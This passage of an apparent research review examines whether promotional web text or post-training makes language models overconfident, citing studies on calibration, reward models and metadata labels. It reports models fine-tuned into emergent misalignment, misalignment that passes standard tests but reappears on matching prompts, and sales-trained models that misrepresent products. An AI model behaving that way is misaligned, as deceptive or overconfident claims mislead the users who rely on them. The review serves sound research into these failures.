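Promotional text differs from careful writing in its tone and in how often it is wrong. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) held the tone roughly constant and varied how wrong the training answers were. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, sorted into five levels from slightly wrong to absurd. They trained control models on correct answers. In mathematics and trivia, the instructions for writing the answers banned hedging in both the correct and the wrong versions.

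In mathematics, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the lowest level of wrongness to over 60% at the highest. The researchers also looked for changes in eight personality traits, using a direction in the model's activations for each trait. On 50 neutral questions, overconfidence, dishonesty and Machiavellianism increased most, and overconfidence increased more as the training answers became more wrong.

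The slightly wrong answers were just as unhedged as the more wrong ones, so a lack of hedging can't explain why the more wrong answers had a larger effect. If the same applies to promotional text, confident false claims could make a model more overconfident in general, while correct claims stated just as confidently might do little harm.

The direction may not measure overconfidence in the ordinary sense, though. It may partly detect falsehood, because the training answers also scored higher on it as they became more wrong, even though their tone was meant to stay the same. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't compare the models' stated confidence with their accuracy.

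Their explanation also fits tout text poorly. They found more misalignment when the answers a model learned to give contradicted its beliefs more strongly. If a model gives Northfield a 50% chance of winning on Saturday, the sentence "Northfield will win" contradicts its beliefs only mildly, far less than a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in the Gulf of Mexico might. Early in pretraining, a model also has hardly any beliefs that the text could contradict.

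### How well the findings replicate

Emergent misalignment from bad advice has replicated much better than the original result with insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. Insecure code consistently caused misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Reckless medical advice caused it in all 12. Schreiber and Goldstein note that this advice overlaps with the test questions about safety and harm, so some of the effect may be less surprising.

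Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, fell in seven of the 12 models trained on medical advice. In four of the six cases that Schreiber and Goldstein examined further, developers could have avoided the fall by stopping training earlier, after the model had learned at least 90% of what it would learn about giving bad advice. Untruthfulness on other subjects therefore seems to come partly from training for too long on the same narrow data. Schreiber and Goldstein also criticise the eight questions used in most of this research. Betley and colleagues chose them because the answers were interesting, and the questions gave a misalignment rate of 20%, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

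Fine-tuning on bad advice can misalign small models too. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, and each of the resulting models gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the original model. The model trained on wrong career advice, the subject closest to self-help, was most misaligned on questions about safety and harm, but was also misaligned on some about everyday relationships.

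### Training a model to sell

Training a model on the most popular of its own advertisements can also teach it to overclaim. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write pitches for 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. For each product, 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between two pitches. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the customers' comments.

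They tested the models on 1,024 other products. GPT-4o compared each pitch with the product's description and flagged misrepresentations. The table shows how often it flagged one. It also shows each trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus the 50% expected if the two were equally persuasive.

| Model and training | Win rate above 50% (points) | Pitches with misrepresentation (%) |
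|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91 |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 0.08 | 1.43 |
| Qwen, winning pitches and comments | 0.52 | 1.27 |
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28 |
| Llama, winning pitches | 6.26 | 2.41 |
| Llama, winning pitches and comments | 5.93 | 2.60 |

Misrepresentation rose in every case, by as much as 57% in relative terms, but the absolute changes were small. Assuming each model wrote one pitch per product, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to about 15, and Llama's from about 23 to about 27. According to the paper's abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the table the sales figure is for Llama trained on winning pitches alone, and the deception figure is for Llama trained on comments as well.

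The link between misrepresentation and successful selling is also weak. Qwen had the largest increase in misrepresentation but barely became more persuasive. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so the increase in misrepresentation might come from fine-tuning on any pitches. A model fine-tuned on randomly chosen pitches would have been a better control. Real buyers did prefer the trained Llama's descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

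The misleading pitches clearly overclaim. One pitch for a watch case advertised "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another described the case only as made from "high-quality materials", which is too vague to disprove. El and Zou didn't measure stated confidence or hedging, and they tested the sales models only on sales pitches, so the experiment can't show whether the models would also overclaim when answering a medical question.

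The experiment may be better evidence of how promotional text comes to exist than of how training on it affects a model. If buyers reward exaggerated pitches, sellers who overclaim will prosper and write more of the web. A model pretrained on that text learns to imitate it but gets no feedback from customers. Training on customers' choices would happen in post-training, where ordinary reward training could have a similar effect.

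### Concentrated doses and diluted text

In most of these experiments, the bad text came at the end of training and made up much or all of the data at that stage, while in pretraining, promotional text is spread among trillions of tokens of other material. Several of the fine-tuning studies varied the mixture, and their results suggest that the effect depends on what other text is included with the bad text.

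Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of correct and subtly wrong health advice, and found misalignment once a quarter of the answers were wrong. With code, misalignment appeared only once three quarters of the examples were insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, even though they still measured no misalignment. A change in overconfidence could likewise begin before a test of ordinary answers detects it.

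*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes mixing the three data sets from Turner and colleagues with an equal amount of general chat. Only one of the six resulting models, trained on risky financial advice, still showed clear misalignment, at 18%. This seems to suggest that ordinary text easily counteracts the effect of bad advice.

But dilution can hide a behaviour instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on diluted bad data could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the bad data. The source-mixture formula predicts this, because adding general chat to the training data makes a tipster a less likely source for a chemistry answer but not for a betting preview.

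Even when promotional text is a small share of the training data, there can be a lot of it. FineWeb-Edu has about 1.3 trillion tokens. Wettig and colleagues applied its filter to another corpus and found that openly promotional formats made up 8.6% of the remaining tokens. If the share is the same in FineWeb-Edu, it contains about 110 billion tokens of such text, some 90,000 times the amount of junk in the Brain Rot experiment. The small experiments can't show whether such a large amount offsets the dilution.

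Later training might remove some of the effect. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o made misaligned by insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But by the end of the longer repair runs, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Similarly, general assistant training could stop a model from sounding like a tipster on most subjects while leaving its betting previews mostly unchanged.

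Researchers could test some of this on existing models. For example, they could ask the models from Zhang and colleagues which printer is more reliable and how sure they are, then compare the answers with those of the clean controls. If the models with planted preferences stated higher confidence, and this survived post-training, it would be the first direct evidence that product claims in pretraining can make an assistant sound more certain.

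## Confidence before and after post-training

The main alternative to the web-text explanation is that assistants become overconfident mostly after pretraining. This is easier to test because many developers release both a base model and its post-trained version, and any difference between the two must come from post-training.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Plots in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterward. According to *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), both reports linked the loss of calibration to "collapsing" output distributions, where the tuned model puts too much probability on too few answers.

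Newer comparisons show the same pattern. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested seven small open models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam.

| Model | ECE: base | ECE: tuned | Right (%): base | Right (%): tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.07 | 0.66 | 11.2 | 14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.02 | 0.64 | 27.9 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.02 | 0.53 | 42.4 | 39.8 |
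| Gemma-3-27B | 0.04 | 0.48 | 49.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.06 | 0.33 | 28.7 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.04 | 0.47 | 32.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | 43.6 | 43.1 |

Post-training changed accuracy by at most three points, so almost all of the extra calibration error must come from higher confidence. If the tuned Gemma-3-27B was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 96%, while its accuracy was 48%. The base models were trained on the same web pages, including advertisements, but their calibration error never exceeded 0.07.

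*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested three ways of asking models for their confidence and found that the tuned models were worse calibrated than the base models each time, whatever chat formatting the prompt used. The paper concludes that post-training is the root cause.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also describes a test in which models rate the same answer twice, once as their own reply and once as something the user wrote. Tuned models are significantly more confident when the answer appears as their own. Post-training teaches a model to treat the assistant's turns as its own, so it is a plausible cause of this difference. But people on the web also tend to stand by what they have just written, and a model could have learned that in pretraining.

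Some researchers now use base models to correct the confidence of tuned models. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from a base model to recover calibrated confidence, and describes an earlier method that rescales a tuned model's probabilities to match its base model's. Both methods make sense only if pretraining has not already made the base model badly overconfident.

These comparisons all use exam or trivia questions, as do the tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, so they don't show how a base model would write about Saturday's match.

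### Which kind of post-training does the damage

Released assistants have usually gone through several post-training stages, so comparing them with their base models can't show which stage changed their confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three methods by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), using the same data each time. Fine-tuning gave an expected calibration error of 0.034, compared with 0.135 for reinforcement learning, and DPO behaved much like reinforcement learning. Because Qwen's developers had already used reinforcement learning on this model, the paper concludes that fine-tuning can repair calibration that reinforcement learning has damaged.

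An invented example shows why the two methods differ. Suppose Northfield wins 55 out of 100 matches like Saturday's. A model that learns from examples of past results has the lowest loss when it gives Northfield a probability of 55%. Reinforcement learning that pays one point for naming the winner works differently:

- Naming each team as often as it wins earns 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505 points per match.
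- Always naming Northfield earns 0.55.

The reward therefore pushes the model towards naming Northfield every time. Researchers who sampled 50 answers and used the share that agreed as a measure of confidence would find 100% confidence in a prediction that is right 55% of the time. The reward can produce this overconfidence even if the pretraining data contains no text by tipsters.

Fine-tuning doesn't always help, though. *BaseCal* cites earlier studies that found overconfidence after instruction tuning and after RLHF. The training data in *Know When You're Wrong* covered the same seven tasks as the tests and included exercises in which the model judged its own answers. Ordinary example answers contain no such exercises and may all sound equally sure.

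### How annotators and reward models treat doubt

Calibration scores don't measure tone. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted boosters and hedges in model outputs, then looked for the training stage that changed the balance between them.

In the first experiment, nine assistants from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families each answered 284 exam questions with 49 different prompts. When the prompt didn't ask for a sign of certainty, only 5% of answers contained a booster (wording that expresses confidence) or a hedge (wording that expresses doubt). When it did ask, 65% had some kind of marker. Across all the prompts except the plain one, 20% of answers had a booster and 14% had a hedge. Answers with boosters were right more often than answers with hedges, 53% of the time compared with 32%, but almost half of the boosted answers were still wrong.

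An assistant can mislead people without using boosters such as "guaranteed", because a plainly worded answer can also sound confident. In a trivia game, 25 people saw the opening words of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time after a booster, and just as often after a plain opening like "The answer is". After a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

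Zhou and colleagues gave the same prompts to earlier versions of the models to find where the preference for boosters came from. GPT-3's base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers both used more hedges than boosters, but the version trained with RLHF used more boosters. Llama 2's base versions also used more hedges, and its chat versions used more boosters. Those chat versions had been through both fine-tuning and RLHF, so only the GPT-3 comparison points to RLHF in particular.

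The base models that Zhou and colleagues tested had learned from a great deal of web text, yet they hedged more than they expressed certainty. This is some evidence against the claim that promotional text makes overclaiming a model's default. The source formula may partly explain the result, because an exam question with an instruction to express certainty is unlikely to make a model write like a salesperson. The study didn't test prompts about betting or investing.

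RLHF relies on a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project with questions about capital cities, using 30 common ways of marking confidence. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with an expression of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86.

Statements with hedges clearly score lowest, but those with boosters also score well below plain statements. A model that learned only from these scores would drop both "guaranteed" and "I think", and would write "Northfield will win on Saturday". That sentence still overclaims, though its tone is neutral rather than promotional.

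Zhou and colleagues then examined the four preference datasets used to train this reward model. Each dataset contains pairs of texts, one chosen and one rejected.

| Marker | In chosen texts (%) | In rejected texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Boosters | 2.72 | 2.95 |
| Hedges | 4.47 | 5.02 |

Hedges and expressions of certainty are both slightly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than ones that expressed certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty but don't favor certainty itself.

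That conclusion needs some care because hedged answers from the nine assistants were wrong more often than boosted ones. If the same is true of the preference data, annotators who preferred correct answers would reject hedges more often. One of the four data sets is also synthetic. The reward model test is less confounded because it varied the marker across the same kind of simple question.

The reward model's scores also seem to exaggerate the annotators' preference for plain statements over hedges. If the scores work in the usual way, a difference of d points corresponds to a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ) that people prefer the higher-scoring text. The 5.89-point difference between plain statements and hedges gives 99.7%, far more than the small bias in the data would justify. Texts in the data differ in many ways besides hedging, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a weak human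 preference could become a strong training signal.

Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models also tend to favour responses that report high numerical confidence scores, regardless of quality. They proposed a reward that takes confidence into account.

RLHF can also make a model adjust its confidence to suit the user's beliefs, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes. If a user asks for a bet that is certain to win, the model may then offer one because it is agreeing with them, even if it never learned from betting tips.

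### Errors from clean text

Kalai and colleagues argue that base models would make false statements even if every sentence in the training data were true. Their proof compares writing with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors when half are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can do this sorting if a statement counts as valid whenever the model's probability for it is above a certain threshold. In the simplest case, they show that:

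error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The last term, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration. It compares how often statements above the threshold occur in the model's writing and in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by raising or lowering the probabilities of all those statements together.

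For a person the training data never mentions, one possible birthday is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so it classifies every date as an error. It therefore misclassifies all the valid statements, which are half of the total. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 ≈ 0.997 whenever the model names a date.

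A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors but predict its training text badly. The expected error rate depends on how many facts are rare. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The theory explains why models write falsehoods, but it explains less well why they sound sure. A calibrated base model that guesses an unknown birthday gives the date it picks a probability of only 1 in 365. The sentence still sounds certain because biographies state birthdays without hedging. The model can therefore write a falsehood because it lacks information, in a confident tone it learned from reference text.

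The theory also doesn't rule out an effect of promotional text. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training data to show that errors arise even then, and they say real data may cause more. They list "garbage in, garbage out" as a separate cause, with conspiracy theories as an example, but don't model it. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, a statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the distribution of documents the model learns from. Under that definition, a tipster's false guarantee would be a fact, and a model that repeated it wouldn't be hallucinating.

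### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the most common benchmarks reward guessing instead. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit.

Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to four equally likely answers, so a guess has a 25% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing earns 0.25 points on average. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses gains about 25 points and gives about 75 false answers, but a leaderboard based on accuracy shows only the gain.

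Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if they are more than a stated percentage sure, and deducting points for errors. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points, so a guess with probability p of being right earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The table shows the result for a guess with a 25% chance of being right.

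| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.25 | Guess |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.06 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | −0.50 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 3 | −2.00 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −6.50 | "I don't know" |

(The paper prints a cost of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

This argument explains why models rarely decline to answer. It explains less well why they don't hedge, because a grader who only checks the answer would probably also accept "I think it's Nouakchott, but I'm not sure". A bias against hedges in reward models would explain the missing "I think", so the two explanations cover different parts of overclaiming. Kalai and colleagues also assume that developers train their models to do well on such tests. This is very plausible, but they infer it from the tests, not from developers' training records.

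### Components that raise stated confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* looked for the parts of a network that produce inflated ratings. It used two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model answered factual questions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The method had four steps:

1. Take a question that the model answered wrongly, and replace its answer with the right one, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged.
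2. Compare how strongly the model prefers high ratings, such as 90, to low ones, such as 10, in the two versions.
3. Keep the cases where inserting the right answer made the model much less confident, which means it had been surer of its own mistake than of the truth.
4. Trace which connections and components account for the difference.

Removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than half a million, eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high ratings. The most important components were much the same across three sets of questions. For Qwen, eight of the top ten were the same on all three.

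Adjusting the top ten components on one question set cut Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.018. A milder adjustment gave Llama a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 instead of 0.161). The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so it also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Part of the improvement in ECE may therefore have come from moving all the ratings closer to the model's average accuracy, without better separating right answers from wrong ones.

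If the same components raise ratings on every set of questions, the model seems to express high confidence in general. If it were imitating different sources, the components should vary more with the topic. However, all three sets were factual questions followed by the same request for a number, so they were unlikely to make the model write like a tipster.

The larger limitation is that the study, like TracVC, used only tuned models. Post-training may have created these components, or they may have already been there. Base models can show a similar tendency, as the smaller ones did in the study by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues. Qwen and Meta have released the base versions of both models, so researchers could repeat the tracing on them. If the same components already favoured high ratings, pretraining would be at least partly responsible.

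### Differences between developers

Current assistants differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. Its questions cover 42 topics and come from academic and industry sources. The current version has 3,000 questions, and models answer without tools, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page.

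Its hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. As Artificial Analysis (2025) defines it:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

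The October page also gives each model's score on an index that adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores refusals. The proposal by Kalai and colleagues scores answers the same way at its 50% threshold. One can estimate from the index and the hallucination rate how many of 100 questions each model got right, got wrong or refused.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Attempted answers that were right |
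|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |

Opus ranks first in accuracy and Argon last, but the order is reversed for how far a user can trust the answers they get. Opus probably got some of its extra right answers by guessing, as the argument about benchmarks predicts, though it may also have learned more facts.

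Differences in post-training are much more likely than promotional web text to explain why models' guessing rates are as far apart as 4% and 59%. Developers don't publish their full training data, but they all draw heavily on the public web, so if promotional text were the main reason for guessing, the rates would probably be closer together. Companies use different filters and licensed sources, but those differences are unlikely to account for such a large gap.

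Changes within one company suggest the same thing. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate also fell from 60% to 54% when GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after only a week (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol*, 2026). OpenAI probably didn't replace its pretraining data in that week, though it could have been working on both models for months. Artificial Analysis doesn't report how the models' training changed.

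Small differences between these rates mean little if the rates come from different versions of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon in September, but the figure was 4% after an update to the questions. GPT-6 Astra's rate only fell from 51% to 50%. The firm also ran the Gemini models at their high reasoning setting and the others at maximum, but that seems unlikely to explain a difference of 40 points or more.

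The benchmark is also a narrow measure of overclaiming. It records whether a model attempts an answer, but not whether a wrong answer was hedged or guaranteed. It has no questions about the results of upcoming matches, because its answers come from authoritative sources. Argon could decline half of the factual questions and still write match previews that overstate how certain the result is.

### Selecting a style that pretraining supplied

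Defenders of the web-text explanation can accept most of this evidence. Post-training usually changes how likely a model is to give responses it can already produce. If the base model has learned from web text to write like a tipster, an analyst or an encyclopaedia, rewards may determine which of these styles the assistant uses. One would expect a wide spread between developers if they selected different styles from similar base models.

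The argument can be made more precise. In RLHF, developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. In theory, the best response to this penalty is to multiply the odds of one style over another by a fixed factor, which is larger when the difference in reward is larger and the penalty is weaker:

odds after = odds before × selection factor

In the earlier example of an evenly matched game, the base model wrote "certain to win" in 73% of previews, and in 29% if the developer had removed nine tenths of the tipsters' pages. The table shows how often each version of the model would use the phrase after different amounts of selection. It leaves out fine-tuning on example answers, which would normally come before selection.

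| Effect of post-training | Selection factor | All tipster pages kept | 90% of tipster pages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours careful wording | 0.1 | 21% | 4% |
| No preference | 1 | 73% | 29% |
| Slightly favours sure wording | 3 | 89% | 55% |
| Strongly favours sure wording | 100 | 99.6% | 98% |

Pretraining data still makes a large difference to how confident the finished assistant sounds when post-training selects only weakly for or against confident wording. If post-training strongly favors confident wording, that style becomes dominant even if it was rare in the base model, so the pretraining data makes almost no difference. Removing promotional text would then achieve very little unless the developer also changed the rewards.

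Existing experiments don't show which row is closest to real assistants. Fan and colleagues found that differences in confidence between pretrained models partly survived fine-tuning on example answers, but they didn't then apply reinforcement learning. GPT-3's reversal from hedges to boosters suggests that selection can change which style dominates, at least on exam questions.

The selection argument also has the weakness that it can explain almost any result. Whether an assistant turns out confident or careful, one can say that post-training selected the matching style, the tipster's or the analyst's. Nor does the argument show that a confident style came from promotional text, since reference text could supply it too. The web-text explanation would gain support only if the selected style had features specific to selling, such as guarantees, urgency or silence about drawbacks. Researchers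 could count these features in match previews by a base model and by the assistant made from it, and compare both with tipsters' and analysts' pages on the same matches.

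## Telling the model where a text comes from

Pretraining text usually carries no record of who published it, so a model has to infer from the wording whether a tipster or a statistician wrote a match preview. If developers added the source, the model could learn to associate "guaranteed" with betting sites, and their text might have little effect on its other answers. Several groups have tried labelling text this way, but nearly all measured accuracy or toxicity rather than confidence.

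### From good and bad tags to web addresses

An early version of the idea kept bad text in the training data but marked it as bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. A classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it based on the score. When they prompted the trained model with the "good" tag, its text had an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without tags.

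Deleting the most toxic documents reduced toxicity less than tagging did, and left the model further from GPT-3, which served as a rough standard of general ability. Tagging also worked much better from the start of pretraining than when it was added in fine-tuning. One weakness is that the same classifier tagged the training text and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned what kinds of toxicity it misses.

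Korbak and colleagues found that tagging individual sentences worked substantially better than tagging longer stretches of text. Sentence tags would suit pages with only a sentence or two of sales talk, but an unfounded prediction is harder for a classifier to recognise than an insult.

Later researchers replaced the classifier's verdicts with information that web crawls already contain. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's web address before its text. Their method has two stages:

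1. For the first 90% of training, every document follows a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss counts only the document's own tokens, so the model learns to use the address but not to write it.
2. For the last 10%, the documents appear without addresses, so that the model also works on ordinary prompts.

The second stage is essential. A model that saw addresses throughout training averaged only 50.3% on ten benchmarks when the prompts had no addresses. The table shows results for models with 1.6 billion parameters, including scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

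| Training | Billions of tokens | Average of ten benchmarks (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Standard, with a further quality filter | 160 | 56.0 | 37.8 |
| Standard, for longer | 240 | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| With addresses | 160 | 56.7 | 38.5 |

The model trained with web addresses matched the average score of a model trained on 50% more text, so it needed 33% less text. The TruthfulQA score rose by 3.3 points, but this is weak evidence that addresses make a model more truthful, because each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once.

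When the researchers replaced every address with a random string, the average was still 56.7%. Marking which pages came from the same site was enough to help the model, even without information about the site's reputation.

A web address in the prompt also changed the model's answers. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% after the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's text several times less toxic. The Fact Monster address may have raised accuracy by suggesting that a quiz question would follow, rather than by signaling a trustworthy source.

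### Prompts that don't identify a source

Users rarely put a web address in front of a question. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when such information is missing, using strings of symbols generated by artificial grammars. Each grammar had five levels with two possible sets of rules at each, giving 32 combinations. Labels identified the rules that had produced a string at one, three or all five levels. Half the training strings had blanks instead of labels.

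The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a string without a label. The table shows the percentage of completed strings that were grammatical.

| Levels labelled in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| One | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| Three | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| Five | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

Detailed labels ruined the model's performance on the shortest prompts. With longer prompts, labels at one or three levels usually helped a little, but labels at all five levels never clearly helped.

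Higuchi and colleagues explain this with an equation of the same form as the source-mixture formula. Labels make it easier to learn how to write under each set of rules, but they give the model less practice at working out which rules apply. A classifier trained on the models' activations supported this explanation. For models trained with three or five levels of labels, it could identify the rules no better than chance after five symbols. A prompt such as "Who wins on Saturday?" may be as uninformative as those five symbols.

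The same study also measured the expected calibration error (ECE) for the next symbol on strings without labels, which did not differ significantly between models trained with and without labels. This doesn't show that labels leave an assistant's confidence unchanged. The average loss at each position was also practically identical across the models, even though some completed 81% of short prompts correctly and others none, so averages over single symbols can miss failures in whole strings. Artificial strings also contain no facts for a model to be overconfident about.

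Gains on real web pages are smaller. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. With five solved examples in the prompt, a model trained with full web addresses averaged 47.8% on nine benchmarks, versus 46.7% for a standard model, and it needed only 60 billion tokens to match the standard model's score. Without the examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Training with addresses therefore seemed to need longer prompts to produce a clear gain, but it did no harm when prompts were short.

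Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi could not reproduce the improvement from the two-stage method, perhaps because they used different data and test software. Their version scored 46.7%, the same as standard training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that full web addresses work better than site names alone, while Gao and colleagues found almost no difference.

Labelling pages by educational quality, or by topic and format, did not improve accuracy on ordinary prompts. The quality labels may not have helped because FineWeb-Edu contains only pages with high scores, so the labels varied little. The format labels came from the scheme of Wettig and colleagues, which includes product pages and ads. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to labelling promotional text, but it did not test whether the model wrote more confidently under a "Product Page" label.

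Topic and format labels did help when the researchers put a suitable one in the prompt, raising the average from 46.7% to 47.5%. They could also exaggerate a label's influence by changing the scores from which the model picks its next token:

adjusted score = score without label + 1.5 × (score with label − score without label)

A developer could use this to push a model towards an analyst's style, but the researchers warn that the adjusted probabilities no longer faithfully represent the model's uncertainty. The prose might therefore become more careful even though the probabilities could no longer be used to judge how confident the model is.

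### Learning which sources to trust

A label would be more useful if the model also learned how much to trust the source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages to test whether it would learn this (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*).

In the first stage, the model read questions and answers about famous people whose names the researchers had replaced with random aliases. It also read definitions saying which alias belonged to whom. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers and the other only for definitions that didn't. In the second stage, the model read only new definitions, with no questions that could confirm or contradict them. It still learned more from definitions with the reliable tag,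 and later answered more questions correctly about the people they named.

The difference was small but clear over 20 repetitions, and it grew with model size. When the researchers made both tags equally reliable, the model stopped distinguishing between them. However, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did best on definitions with a tag it had never seen, which doesn't fit the idea of learned trust. The researchers could not explain this result.

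A model could learn in this way that a tipster is unreliable, but only if its training data also included match results. Even then, it would learn only who picks more winners. The tipster and the analyst in the Northfield example pick the same team and are right equally often, so the model would not learn from this to prefer the analyst. Touts who repeat one another could even seem reliable, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of a similar danger with conspiracy theories.

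Marking sources can also affect how much knowledge a model stores. In *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), one eighth of the training text consisted of useful biographies of invented people, with each fact appearing 100 times. The rest was junk biographies of 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the model could learn almost nothing about them. The junk cut the amount of useful knowledge the model stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20. Putting a special token before every useful biography reduced that factor to two, even though the model was given no explanation of what the token meant.

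When the junk was highly repetitive, covering only 1,000 people, the model stored as much useful knowledge as it did without junk. By analogy, repetitions of "guaranteed to win" would take up little capacity, while product pages full of one-off serial numbers and specifications would take up more. Lost capacity matters for overclaiming because a model that knows fewer facts but answers in the same tone is overconfident more often.

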